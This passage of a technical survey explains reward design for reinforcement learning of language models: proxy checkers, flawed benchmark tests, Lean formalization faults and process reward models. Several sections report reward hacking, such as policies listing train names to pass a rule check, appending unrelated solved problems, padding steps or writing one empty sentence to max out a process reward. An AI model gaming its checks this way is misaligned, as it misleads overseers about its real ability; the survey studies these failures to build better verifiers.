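| Alternative setting | 1 | 52.4% | 88.3% |

In the main setting, round-trip accuracy rose by 7.0 points and exact match by only 0.4, so measuring only exact match would have missed nearly all of the change. After training, at least 32% of the model's first choices differed from the record but still passed the forward check (90.1% round-trip accuracy minus 57.9% exact match), compared with at least 26% before.

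The alternative setting that gave no reward for passing only the forward check had the highest round-trip accuracy and the lowest exact match, the opposite of what its reward would suggest. Lan and colleagues don't identify a cause. All three settings also reward matches with the record, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of forward feedback.

### Why the forward model is a proxy

The forward model predicts the outcome of a reaction, and its predictions can be wrong. If the policy proposes reactants that the model wrongly predicts will produce the target molecule, training reinforces them. This wouldn't show up in the reported accuracy, because Lan and colleagues used the same forward model to compute the reward and to score the test. Some of the 7.0 points could therefore come from fitting the model's errors. The reward also doesn't account for the price of the reactants, the conditions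 the reaction needs or how much product it yields.

Rankings by human experts provide a separate check. For each of 131 randomly chosen test cases, organic chemists ranked three anonymous sets of reactants by how feasible the synthesis looked. One set came from the patent record, one from RetroRLFF, and one from EditRetro, an earlier model with a higher exact-match accuracy (60.8%) than RetroRLFF.

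| Comparison | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetroRLFF against the record | 94 | 1 | 36 |
| RetroRLFF against EditRetro | 89 | 4 | 38 |
| EditRetro against the record | 59 | 19 | 53 |

The chemists preferred RetroRLFF's proposal to the recorded one in 72% of cases, which is strong evidence that the record is a poor standard for judging alternatives. They also preferred RetroRLFF's proposals to those of the model that more often matches the record. For one target, the recorded reaction uses a tin compound, while RetroRLFF proposed one that would avoid tin-containing waste. Chemists would still have to confirm that the proposed reaction affects the intended part of the molecule.

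The experts didn't rank proposals from the same model before reinforcement learning, so the rankings don't measure how much the new reward contributed. No one ran the reactions in a laboratory either.

### Taking the best match among known routes

Another way to handle many valid answers in chemistry is to collect more reference answers. In *Reinforced Reasoning for End-to-End Retrosynthetic Planning*, Zuo, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to plan whole routes from purchasable starting materials to the target. Their reward compares the proposed starting materials with every known set for that target and uses the best match. It measures the match by Jaccard similarity, the number of materials two sets share divided by the number that appear in either.

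A readable plan earns 0.5. It earns another 1.5 if its starting molecules exactly match any known set, and otherwise half of its highest similarity to a known set. Suppose the known sets are {A, B, C} and {A, D}. A plan that starts from A and B has a similarity of 2/3 to the first set and 1/3 to the second, so it earns 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83. A plan that starts from A and D earns 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 before any deductions. Exact matches lose up to 1.0 for reactions with invalid molecules and for routes longer than the reference.

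Partial credit reduces the number of groups in which every rollout earns the same reward, and it doesn't depend on a forward model's predictions. But a workable plan that starts from E and F earns only 0.5, the same as any readable plan that shares nothing with the known sets. RetroRLFF's forward check could detect such an alternative. The route reward also doesn't test whether the plan's reactions would work, so a plan with the right starting materials and an implausible reaction in the middle can earn full reward if its molecules are valid and the route is short enough.

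Zuo and colleagues' model found a correct route on its first attempt for 45.5% of targets in a standard benchmark, 3.4 percentage points above the previous best.

### Tests that reject working code

Unit tests are the most common property check for code. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for coding agents, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives the model a description of a problem and the code from before the developers fixed it. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while others check that the fix breaks nothing else. The model doesn't see the tests, and its fix has to pass all of them.

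Before SWE-bench Verified was released, three software engineers reviewed each task to remove those with unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every problem the engineers reported.

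| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require details of one particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests too wide: they cover functions that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other serious flaws | 5.1% |
| Total with serious flaws | 59.4% |

The audit covered hard tasks, where flawed tests are more likely to turn up, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Even if the other 362 tasks are sound, though, the 82 flawed ones make up 16% of all 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to the benchmark from a research group that runs it, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10%.

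One of the tasks with narrow tests comes from Pylint, a tool that analyses Python code. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of a codebase, and a user complained that it ignored type hints, the notes in which programmers state what kind of value a variable holds. The developers' fix included a new helper function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, but the test file begins by importing it:

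```
from pylint.pyreverse.utils import get_annotation, get_visibility, infer_node
```

A model can fix the problem by adding the same logic to an existing function or by giving the helper another name. Python then can't import `get_annotation` and stops with an error before it runs any test in the file, so the patch fails even though no test has checked whether the diagrams are right.

As a training reward, this test would work much like a comparison with a reference answer. The policy would learn to guess or remember the expected name. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description doesn't clearly specify, and the model's reasoning included both the parameter and the software version that introduced it.

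Wide tests, which check for more than the task description specifies, cause a different problem. The developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three faults in one function with a single change. The benchmark's description covers only one of the faults, but its tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described fault and then failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, these tasks are too strict, too vague or misleading because they were taken from real software projects.

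A project's developers write tests for their own code, so the tests naturally use its names. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* instead has an agent follow experts' recipes to write behavioural tests adapted to each submitted solution. This should reduce the number of correct solutions rejected for their names or structure, but the reward then depends on how well the agent writes tests.

### Tests that accept wrong code

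Programs can also pass every test and still fail on other inputs. Suppose a task asks for a function that recognises leap years, and the tests cover 2023, 2024 and 2028. A function that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 passes all three tests but wrongly identifies 1900 as a leap year.

Tests commonly have gaps that let wrong solutions pass. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an audit of two collections of coding tasks in which the tests for 25–28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution. The resulting errors are systematic because the same wrong program passes every time.

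Zhang measured how the choice of tests used for reward affects training. The exercises came from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises with about three tests each, and an extended version adds about 105 tests per exercise. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on the same 250 exercises for 400 steps, rewarding one copy for passing the original tests and the other for passing the additional ones. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

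The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. Yet on new exercises, the model trained with the additional tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the model trained with the original tests alone, and the gap was plausibly no larger than 0.75 points. The share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests didn't grow during training. The model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs before training, so training seems to have reinforced existing mistakes without teaching the model to look for gaps in the tests.

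Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs that earned reward from the original tests but failed the additional ones. Only 47.57% of them, weighted by how often they occurred, were definitely wrong. Many of the others failed because of faults in the additional tests. A larger test suite can therefore add false negatives while removing false positives.

These results come from small models and short runs. Other false positives do far more damage. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which the checker wrongly accepted answers with the trigger word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a clean checker. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half of the time, the policy didn't learn to use it. A policy can easily add a word to any answer, but each gap in the MBPP tests lets through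 only a particular wrong program for a particular exercise. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it.

Developers can look for false positives before training. Zhang drew 16 solutions per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. These counts predicted on which exercises training would later reward such programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing the verifier, which means running it on many generated outputs to find wrong ones it accepts. The method applies to code and tool calls. It looks for faults such as treating a program's printed output as evidence that the program works.

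### Proofs of the wrong statement

Proof checkers such as Lean's kernel accept any valid proof of a theorem, so they suit tasks with many solutions. Lean is a language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check, and its kernel is a small program that checks every step of a proof. The kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the translation can be wrong.

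Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five sets of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems. The checks produced 4,833 warnings, and in 398 cases a program could prove a fault. Neither number is a rate of distinct errors, because many problems appear in several variants, and half of the proven faults are unsound axioms in a single set.

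Some faults make a problem easier than its author intended. To specify that N is the smallest period of a sequence, one formal statement included the assumption that no smaller number is a period. But zero is smaller than N, and every sequence trivially repeats with period zero, so the statement's assumptions contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a policy could earn reward without doing the intended mathematics. Similarly, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, solved Problem 124 from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list, but in a weaker form than he intended. Nobody had noticed the difference until the system found a trivial proof.

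Other faults make a true claim impossible to prove. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The rule that a − b + b = a then fails for a = 2 and b = 3, because the left side is 3. No rollout can prove such a statement, so every group for that task is empty. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements by hand. Two proving models had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, one solved three and the other solved two.

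The software around the kernel can fail as well. In older versions of Lean, a bug let one command report success without a complete proof. At least three of the proofs that DeepSeek presented for its model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on the bug. Lean's developers have since fixed it and released a stricter program for checking submitted proofs.

### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied a check that tests a consequence of the right answer. Each task describes some trains and their cars, states which trains go east and which go west, and asks for a general rule that explains the difference. Many differently written rules can be correct, so the checker only tests whether the model's rule gives the right label to every train in the task. In a small example:

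```
Facts:     train0 has a red car, train1 has a blue car
Labels:    train0 goes east, train1 goes west
Rule:      a train goes east if it has a red car
Listing:   train0 goes east
```

The listing labels both trains correctly, so it passes, but it isn't a rule and can't label a new train. Some models made the list look like a rule, for example by writing that a train goes east if it has one of several individually named cars.

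Helff and colleagues rename the trains to detect answers that list them by name instead of giving a rule. They replace train0 and train1 with t1 and t2, keep the colours and labels, and test the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names doesn't. This check needs no reference rule and still accepts any correct rule, however it is worded.

On the 250 hardest tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano gave 184 answers that passed the original check but failed the renamed one. GPT-5 mini gave 59 at its highest reasoning effort, and GPT-5 gave one. Over all 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 mini gave none at low effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Models that, as far as outsiders can tell, had not trained with this type of reward gave none. Two of the three Olmo models that had trained with it also gave none, so such training doesn't always lead to listing.

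A controlled experiment shows that the reward can cause the behaviour. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the original check and one with the renamed check. With the original check, the reward kept rising after about step 250 while the score on renamed tasks levelled off, and by the end the gap between them was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero.

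### Testing the checks before use

Office work such as writing a report from a spreadsheet rarely comes with ready-made tests. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to draft checks for each task, then tests those checks before an agent relies on them. In one example, a weekly report gives a completion rate of 92%, while the source data give 78%. The report would pass a check that the file exists, so a better check recalculates the rate and records the expected and observed values as evidence.

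Reward Engine tests each drafted check on three kinds of labelled example. Control cases should pass, error cases break the requirement on purpose, and boundary cases are near misses. Separate language models label the examples without seeing the checks. When a check disagrees with a label, the system proposes a repair and accepts it only if

- the repaired checks still agree with every label that they agreed with before,
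- they now agree with at least one label that they got wrong, and
- they reach a verdict on every example.

Suppose the checks agree with eight of ten labels. A repair that fixes one of the two disagreements but creates a new one is not acceptable, even though the total stays at eight. When the tests find no more failures or the budget runs out, the system freezes the checks, so any later improvement in the score has to come from better work.

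Feng and colleagues compared the finished checks with the official graders of two benchmarks. When a grader ranked one attempt above another, the checks avoided reversing the order in 82.3% of pairs on one benchmark and 80.5% on the other. The researchers also used the checks to revise and select an agent's work. The share of tasks the agent completed in all three runs rose from 45.0% to 54.0% on the first benchmark and from 78.4% to 83.7% on the second.

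The method's weak point is its labels. They come from language models whose accuracy Feng and colleagues did not measure, and the repair rule preserves agreement with a label whether or not the label is correct. The experiments show that the checks can help to improve and choose finished work. However, Feng and colleagues never updated the agent's parameters, so the experiments do not show how well the checks would work in reinforcement learning, where training would reinforce any wrong work that the checks accept.

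## Scoring each step of the reasoning

A process reward model (PRM) scores the steps of a solution, so it can give different rewards to two rollouts that end in the same answer. It can also separate better from worse attempts when every rollout in a group fails. Both benefits depend on accurate scores, and a policy in training can learn to raise its scores without solving more problems.

### How a process reward model works

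A developer starts by dividing solutions into steps. Uesato and colleagues treated each line as a step, and *VeriGate* splits the text at blank lines. *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) first trained its policy to put each step between tags. In all three cases the policy writes the boundaries, so it can change the number of steps without changing the mathematics.

The developer then labels the steps of many sample solutions and trains a language model to predict the labels. Uesato and colleagues' PRM takes the problem and the solution so far, and estimates the probability that all the steps up to that point are correct. Every step after the first mistake therefore counts as incorrect, even if its own arithmetic is right. Other PRMs, called generative PRMs, write their verdicts as text, sometimes with a reason before each one.

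Developers use PRMs to choose among finished solutions or to reward a policy during training. Either way, they often need one number for the whole solution. The table shows how three ways of combining the scores treat some invented solutions:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, in four steps | 0.9 each | 0.66 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| The same, split into eight steps | 0.9 each | 0.43 | 0.9 | 7.2 |
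| Four steps, one of them doubtful | 0.99, 0.99, 0.4, 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.4 | 3.37 |
| One vague sentence | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The product penalises long solutions, and the sum favours them. The minimum ignores length, but like the product it ranks the vague sentence first, because that sentence makes no claims that could be wrong. The right choice depends partly on what the scores mean. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) used the minimum for a PRM that looks for the first error, but only the last step's score for a PRM that estimates the chance of eventual success.

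### Labels from people

Uesato and colleagues showed annotators the problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to find the first major mistake. They removed about a fifth of the data because annotators disagreed or the problem was ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. Lightman and colleagues later collected PRM800K, which has about 800,000 labels. But Rahman and colleagues point out that it covers only 12,000 problems, and Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of its labels are wrong.

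Human annotators can accept an unusual but valid step. Uesato and colleagues' instructions allowed a step to pass even if it didn't resemble the reference solution. But an annotator who doesn't follow an unfamiliar argument may reject it, especially when a more familiar solution is shown beside it. Harder problems need annotators with more expertise, which makes the labels more expensive.

### Labels from sampled continuations

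A developer can avoid human labels by having a model finish the solution several times from each step. Each step's label is the share of its continuations that reach the right answer.

Take the fraction problem from earlier, whose answer is 14, and the rollout that writes the fraction as 2k/5k, finds k and forgets to double it. With eight continuations from each point, the results might be:

| Last step written | Continuations that end in 14 | Share |
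|---|---|---|
| None, only the problem | 4 of 8 | 0.5 |
| Write the fraction as 2k/5k | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
| 5k = 6k − 7, so k = 7 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 |
| The numerator is 7 | 1 of 8 | 0.125 |

The sharp drop at the last step shows where the mistake is. One continuation still succeeded because the model noticed the error and corrected it. Smaller differences are unreliable, since a success rate estimated from eight continuations has a standard error of 18 percentage points when the true rate is 50%. More samples would reduce the noise, but a ten-step solution already needs 80 continuations at eight per step.

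The share of successful continuations measures how well a particular model can continue from a step, not whether the step is valid. Suppose the model is reliable with equations in x but careless with ratios. It might succeed in six of eight continuations after setting up x / (3x − 7) = 2/5, but in only two of eight after writing 2k/5k. Both steps are valid, but the second gets a much lower label.

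Invalid steps can also get high labels. If a rollout included the unjustified step of multiplying 7 by 2, nearly every continuation would end in 14, and that step's label would be close to 1.

Continuation labels still depend on an answer check, so errors in the check can make the labels wrong. If a task has many acceptable results and the checker stores only one, a valid step towards another result can get a label of zero even when every continuation reaches an acceptable result. Checking whether the result has the required properties, instead of matching it to a stored answer, would remove this problem, but the label would still depend on the model's own strengths.

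### Labels from written critiques

Rahman and colleagues trained a PRM without human labels or an answer key. They had a 14-billion-parameter model write eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. A 32-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family then wrote 16 separate critiques of each solution, with a verdict on every step. The majority verdict on each step became its label. For each solution, the researchers kept one critique that agreed with the majority on every step, and they trained the 14-billion-parameter PRM to write critiques like these.

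To check the labels, Rahman and colleagues annotated 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's verdicts. The majority vote of 16 critiques agreed with them on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single critique. If each critique erred independently on 24% of steps, the majority would be right almost 99% of the time. The actual figure is lower because the critiques tend to be wrong on the same steps.

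Shared errors are a particular danger for unusual steps. A critique can judge a step on its merits, without comparing it to a stored path or having a model finish the solution. But if the critic fails to identify a method as valid, most of its 16 critiques may reject the step, and the vote will then label it definitely wrong even though the verdict is doubtful.

Majority voting improved the labels slightly more than giving the critic the right answer did. On ProcessBench, a test in which a model must find the first wrong step or conclude there is none, the PRM scored 63.9 with labels from a single critique, 66.4 when the critic had seen the answer, and 67.5 with majority labels. The score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on sound ones. Rahman and colleagues say that seeing the answer helped less because a critic with the answer tends to approve flawed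 steps when the solution's final answer is right and reject sound steps when it is wrong.

ProcessBench also allows a rough comparison of the three kinds of label:

| PRM | Source of labels | School problems | Hardest olympiad set | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7 billion parameters | Continuations | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen model trained on PRM800K, 7 billion | People | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
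| ScalePRM, 14 billion | Majority of critiques | 72.0 | 65.7 | 67.5 |

The table doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the underlying models and training problems also differ. The benchmark's own labels come from human experts who looked for errors. This puts Math-Shepherd at a disadvantage because it learned to predict success, and a solution with a flawed step can still succeed.

### Early comparisons of process and outcome supervision

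In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared process-based and outcome-based supervision on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained at least one wrong step.

| Training | How they chose among 96 solutions | Wrong final answer | Wrong reasoning behind a right answer |
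|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for right answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewarded for right answers | Outcome-trained scorer | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitated written solutions | Outcome-trained scorer | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitated written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Models trained on final answers had nearly as low a final-answer error rate as models trained on complete solutions, but they reached far more of their correct answers through faulty reasoning. The process-based models in these rows were trained to imitate human solutions, not by reinforcement learning with a process reward model (PRM). The reasoning figures are rough because they come from 200 problems per model and the annotators often disagreed.

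Uesato and colleagues trained the outcome-based scorer to predict, after every step, whether the final answer would be right, but its predictions matched human labels of the steps more closely than the outcomes it had learned from. When they used this scorer to select solutions for further training, the resulting model made reasoning errors in 3.4% of its right answers, against 3.8% for a model trained with the PRM. They warn that this may be specific to GSM8K, because checking the steps may be the best way to predict the answer in easy arithmetic.

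In 2023, Lightman and colleagues moved to harder competition problems and used PRM800K to train a process reward model that chose among finished solutions. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) reports that this model performed about 8% better than an outcome-trained scorer. Choosing among solutions is easier than supplying a training reward because the model that writes the solutions stays fixed and can't adapt to the scorer's mistakes.

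DeepSeek trained R1 without a PRM. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), DeepSeek's researchers made this choice because checks of final answers and code seemed to provide enough signal, and because a PRM would have given the policy another reward to exploit. R1's success showed that a PRM isn't necessary for strong reasoning in domains with reliable checks, but not whether a good PRM would have helped.

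*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports abandoning process rewards after finding that none helped across three model sizes and two datasets. The experiments split the reasoning into steps by sentence, line or tags, and scored the steps using a language model, rules or the policy's own uncertainty. Any plausible reward for steps was specific to one kind of task, so one designed for linear algebra didn't suit logical inference.

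### Rewarding steps that match a stored solution

A controlled comparison from July 2026 strongly favoured process rewards. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, using GRPO with five rollouts per problem, and varied only the reward.

| Reward | Accuracy on 1,319 test problems |
|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% |
| 90% steps, 10% final answer | 61.1% |
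| 50% steps, 50% final answer | 57.4% |
| Final answer only | 53.8% |
| 10% steps, 90% final answer | 49.3% |

In this study, a program rather than a PRM computes the process reward. It compares each step the policy writes with the intermediate calculations in GSM8K's stored solution. The reward is the share of steps that match, with a penalty if the policy writes more than 1.5 times as many steps as the stored solution. A rollout with three matching steps out of four earns 0.75 even if its final answer is wrong, so a weak model can learn from groups in which no rollout reaches the correct answer.

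Such a reward suits GSM8K because most of its problems take only a few arithmetic steps and leave little room for alternative solutions. But on the fraction problem, a stored solution in terms of x might never produce the number 7, so a rollout that correctly found k = 7 would get no credit for that step. *Improving Medical VQA through Trajectory-Aware Process Supervision* (2026) uses a looser comparison for questions about medical images, measuring how close the policy's steps are in meaning to the stored steps. A paraphrase can then earn credit, but a different valid argument may still lose credit.

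The study's results on reasoning quality point in the opposite direction from its accuracy figures. Palandye and colleagues say in their abstract that the process reward produced more valid reasoning, but their detailed results show the opposite. On 45 test problems, they judged 22% of the reasoning valid after training on steps only, 40% after training on final answers only and 56% before any training. The model trained on steps was also furthest from the reference length. The sample is small, but it does not support the idea that matching calculations teaches coherent argument.

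### Training with critiques as the reward

Rahman and colleagues tested their PRM as a reward for a seven-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. After judging every step, the PRM writes a final yes-or-no verdict on the solution, and this verdict is the reward for the whole rollout.

| Training | Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Supervised only | 34.5% |
| Answer matching | 43.9% |
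| PRM that gives only verdicts | 44.1% |
| PRM that gives a reason before each verdict | 47.4% |

The better PRM beat answer matching without access to any reference answers. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so a single attempt per problem gives a noisy score. But the gap remains, at about 45.2% to 41.4%, when scores are averaged over 16 attempts per problem. The verdicts may help because they can reject right answers with flawed reasoning. They also carry over some knowledge from the 32-billion-parameter critic, which answer matching can't do.

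The PRM that writes reasons produced the better policy, even though it scored lower on ProcessBench (65.7 against 67.5), which tests how well a PRM finds errors. A developer therefore can't choose a PRM for training by its error-finding score alone.

Rahman and colleagues also tried using the verdicts on individual steps. Their best method applies the whole rollout's advantage only to the steps marked correct if the advantage is positive, and only to those marked incorrect if it is negative. In the earlier rollout that fails to double k, training would then discourage the last line without penalizing the correct ones. On three benchmarks this method averaged 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict alone.

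### When outcome rewards contain enough information

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that learning from one score at the end of a rollout need not require much more data than learning from a score for every step. They consider a fixed set of rollouts, each with only a total reward, which they assume is the sum of hidden rewards for the steps. A learner can look for the step-reward function whose sums best fit the recorded totals, then use it to train a policy as if someone had labelled every step.

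With high probability, the resulting error in a policy's estimated reward is at most a constant times

H^1.5 × √(C × log(|R| / δ) / n)

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of rollouts, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The true reward function has to be among the candidates. C measures how well the data cover the policy. For every situation and action, take how often the policy chooses that action in that situation and divide it by how often the pair occurs in the data. C is the largest of these ratios.

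C concerns single steps, not whole rollouts. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, and the data were generated by tossing a coin at every step. If a policy always takes the first option, each of its choices appears in half of the data, so C is 2. Its complete sequence of choices appears in one rollout out of 1,024. Earlier analyses suggested that learning from outcomes might require coverage of complete sequences, which becomes exponentially harder as tasks get longer. Jia and colleagues show that coverage of single steps is enough for learning from outcomes, as it is for process supervision.

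The proof relies on different rollouts passing through the same situations. Suppose the fitted function overrates one opening and underrates one ending by the same amount. It still predicts the right total for a rollout that combines the two, so that rollout doesn't reveal the errors. But if other rollouts reach the same situation after that opening and then end differently, the function predicts the wrong totals for them, and fitting it to the correct totals improves it.

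Language models rarely satisfy this condition in a useful way. For a model that writes one token at a time, the situation is usually all the text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps then amounts to coverage of whole rollouts. The theorem still holds, but C can be extremely large.

The theorem also omits factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. In the formula above, the data needed for a given accuracy grows with H³, which is a factor of 1,000 for ten steps. The theorem applies to data collected in advance, whereas GRPO collects new rollouts as the policy changes. It also assumes that outcome and process supervision measure the same reward. If a developer wants sound reasoning and the outcome reward checks only the final answer, no amount of outcome data supplies the missing information. The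 theorem is therefore consistent with Uesato and colleagues' finding that models with similar answer accuracy can differ in how often their reasoning is faulty.

### Rewarding progress instead of promise

Jia and colleagues' other main result is about scores from sampled continuations. The share of successful continuations after a step is an estimate of the step's Q-value, the expected final reward if a given policy continues from there. The step's advantage is its Q-value minus the expected reward before the step. In the table for the fraction problem, the steps have Q-values of 0.75, 0.875 and 0.125, and advantages of +0.25, +0.125 and −0.75.

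Adding up Q-values can reward the wrong solution. Suppose the success rate at the start is 0.5. A correct solution takes two steps with Q-values of 0.9 and 1. Another solution restates the problem in five steps, each with a Q-value of 0.5, and then gives a wrong answer with a Q-value of 0:

| Solution | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, two steps | 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 | 0.4 + 0.1 = +0.5 |
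| Wrong, after five empty steps | 5 × 0.5 + 0 = 2.5 | 5 × 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 |

The advantages add up to the final reward minus the success rate at the start, however many steps the solution has. Since the starting rate is the same for every solution, the policy with the highest expected total advantage also has the highest expected final reward. Jia and colleagues prove this for the advantage function of any policy, including a weak one. They also construct a task in which the best policy under Q-values falls short of the optimum by at least a third of the maximum reward.

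The guarantee requires accurate estimates of the advantage in every state a policy might reach. A real PRM learns from a limited set of solutions, and training makes the policy's solutions less like them. Gupta and Joshi report that a fixed PRM becomes less accurate as the policy changes.

### What policies learn from a flawed scorer

Rahman and colleagues found that their policy exploited the PRM in three ways. One was to attempt the assigned problem and then append an unrelated problem that it could solve, along with the solution, which it did when they placed no limits on format. The PRM scored the appended solution and gave full reward. With two of the scorers, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on the hardest benchmarks and on MATH-500 fell to near zero. The policy stopped doing this when they required a single answer with nothing after it.

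The other two exploits changed the number of steps. One reward gave 40% of its weight to the share of steps marked correct. A solution with one bad step out of four earns 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 from that component, but padding it with 16 trivial correct steps raises this to 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. The policy broke simple sums into many lines, and its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps to 39. Another reward divided each step's score by the number of steps, and under that reward the policy put its whole solution into a single step.

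*VeriGate* compared two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO on competition mathematics. One was rewarded for correct answers, and the other received the product of its step scores from a seven-billion-parameter PRM as its reward. The copy trained on answers scored 71.11% on GSM8K, and the one trained on PRM scores reached 31.16%. (Gupta and Joshi's survey presents this as a collapse from the first score to the second, but the scores come from separate models.) For a seven-billion-parameter policy, the corresponding scores were 92.33% and 92.00%, so the PRM reward did much less damage to the larger policy.

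A PRM can also outperform answer matching when the answers give almost no signal. *VeriGate* trained the small model only on competition problems where all of its earlier rollouts had failed. The model reached 64.5% on GSM8K with the PRM reward and 49.4% with answer matching. This is one reason to use an outcome reward to determine when to apply the PRM, as *VeriGate*'s method does.

Tiwari and colleagues trained another 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on problems from AIME 2024, a demanding American school competition, with a PRM as the only reward. The average reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. They then took the trained model's solutions to the 2025 problems and had a language model reword them without changing the mathematics:

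| Solutions | Average PRM score |
|---|---|
| From the model before training | 0.246 |
| From the trained model | 0.641 |
| From the trained model, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that gain, or 43%. The remaining 57% isn't necessarily due to better reasoning, because accuracy on the training problems had stayed close to zero.

With a different PRM, which penalises the first wrong step, the policy reached the maximum reward within 100 training steps but got every problem wrong. It had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mathematical errors, so its minimum step score is high, like that of the vague sentence in the first table.

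The PRM that rewarded the empty sentence had looked robust in earlier tests. It had withstood a direct search for token strings that would inflate its scores. When Tiwari and colleagues reworded ordinary solutions, its average score changed by only 0.01 (compared with 0.02 for a larger version of the other PRM). Tests on fixed solutions did not reveal its weakness because the policy produced text unlike anything in those tests. The experiment was severe, since the problems were so far beyond the policy's ability that it had little chance of earning reward legitimately.

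A second PRM can help reveal this kind of exploitation. *VeriGate* took a policy trained on one PRM and scored its solutions with both that PRM and another not used in training. The solutions averaged 0.51 on the training PRM and 0.03 on the other. A policy trained with *VeriGate*'s own method, which relies on the PRM only when every rollout fails, averaged 0.20 and 0.14. The two policies solved about the same small share of the problems, so the first policy's higher score on the training PRM reflected a better fit to that PRM rather than more correct answers.

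## Comparing tool calls with a reference sequence

When the steps of a rollout are tool calls, a developer can score them without a trained model. Each call consists of a tool name, parameter names and values, which a program can compare with those in a reference sequence. This process reward is consistent and takes little compute, and the policy can't raise it with empty phrases, as policies did with some PRMs. But a correct sequence can lose credit if it differs from the reference.

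### How partial credit works

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, add up credit for three kinds of match:

- **Tool names:** the number of names that appear in both lists, divided by the number that appear in either.
- **Parameter names:** the same ratio for the parameters of each reference call and the policy's matching call, added up over the reference calls.
- **Parameter values:** one point for each parameter in the reference that has the same value in the matching call.

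The program pairs the policy's calls with the reference calls in whichever way gives the highest total, M. If S is the highest total possible, the reward is

6 × M / S − 3

which runs from −3 to 3. Output in the required format earns one more point.

Suppose the reference is `get_weather(city = "Lisbon", unit = "celsius")` and the policy generates the same call but with Fahrenheit as the unit. The call scores 1 for the tool name, 1 for the parameter names and 1 out of 2 for the values. M is 3 and S is 4, so the reward is 1.5. An all-or-nothing comparison would give this call the same reward as a call to an unrelated tool.

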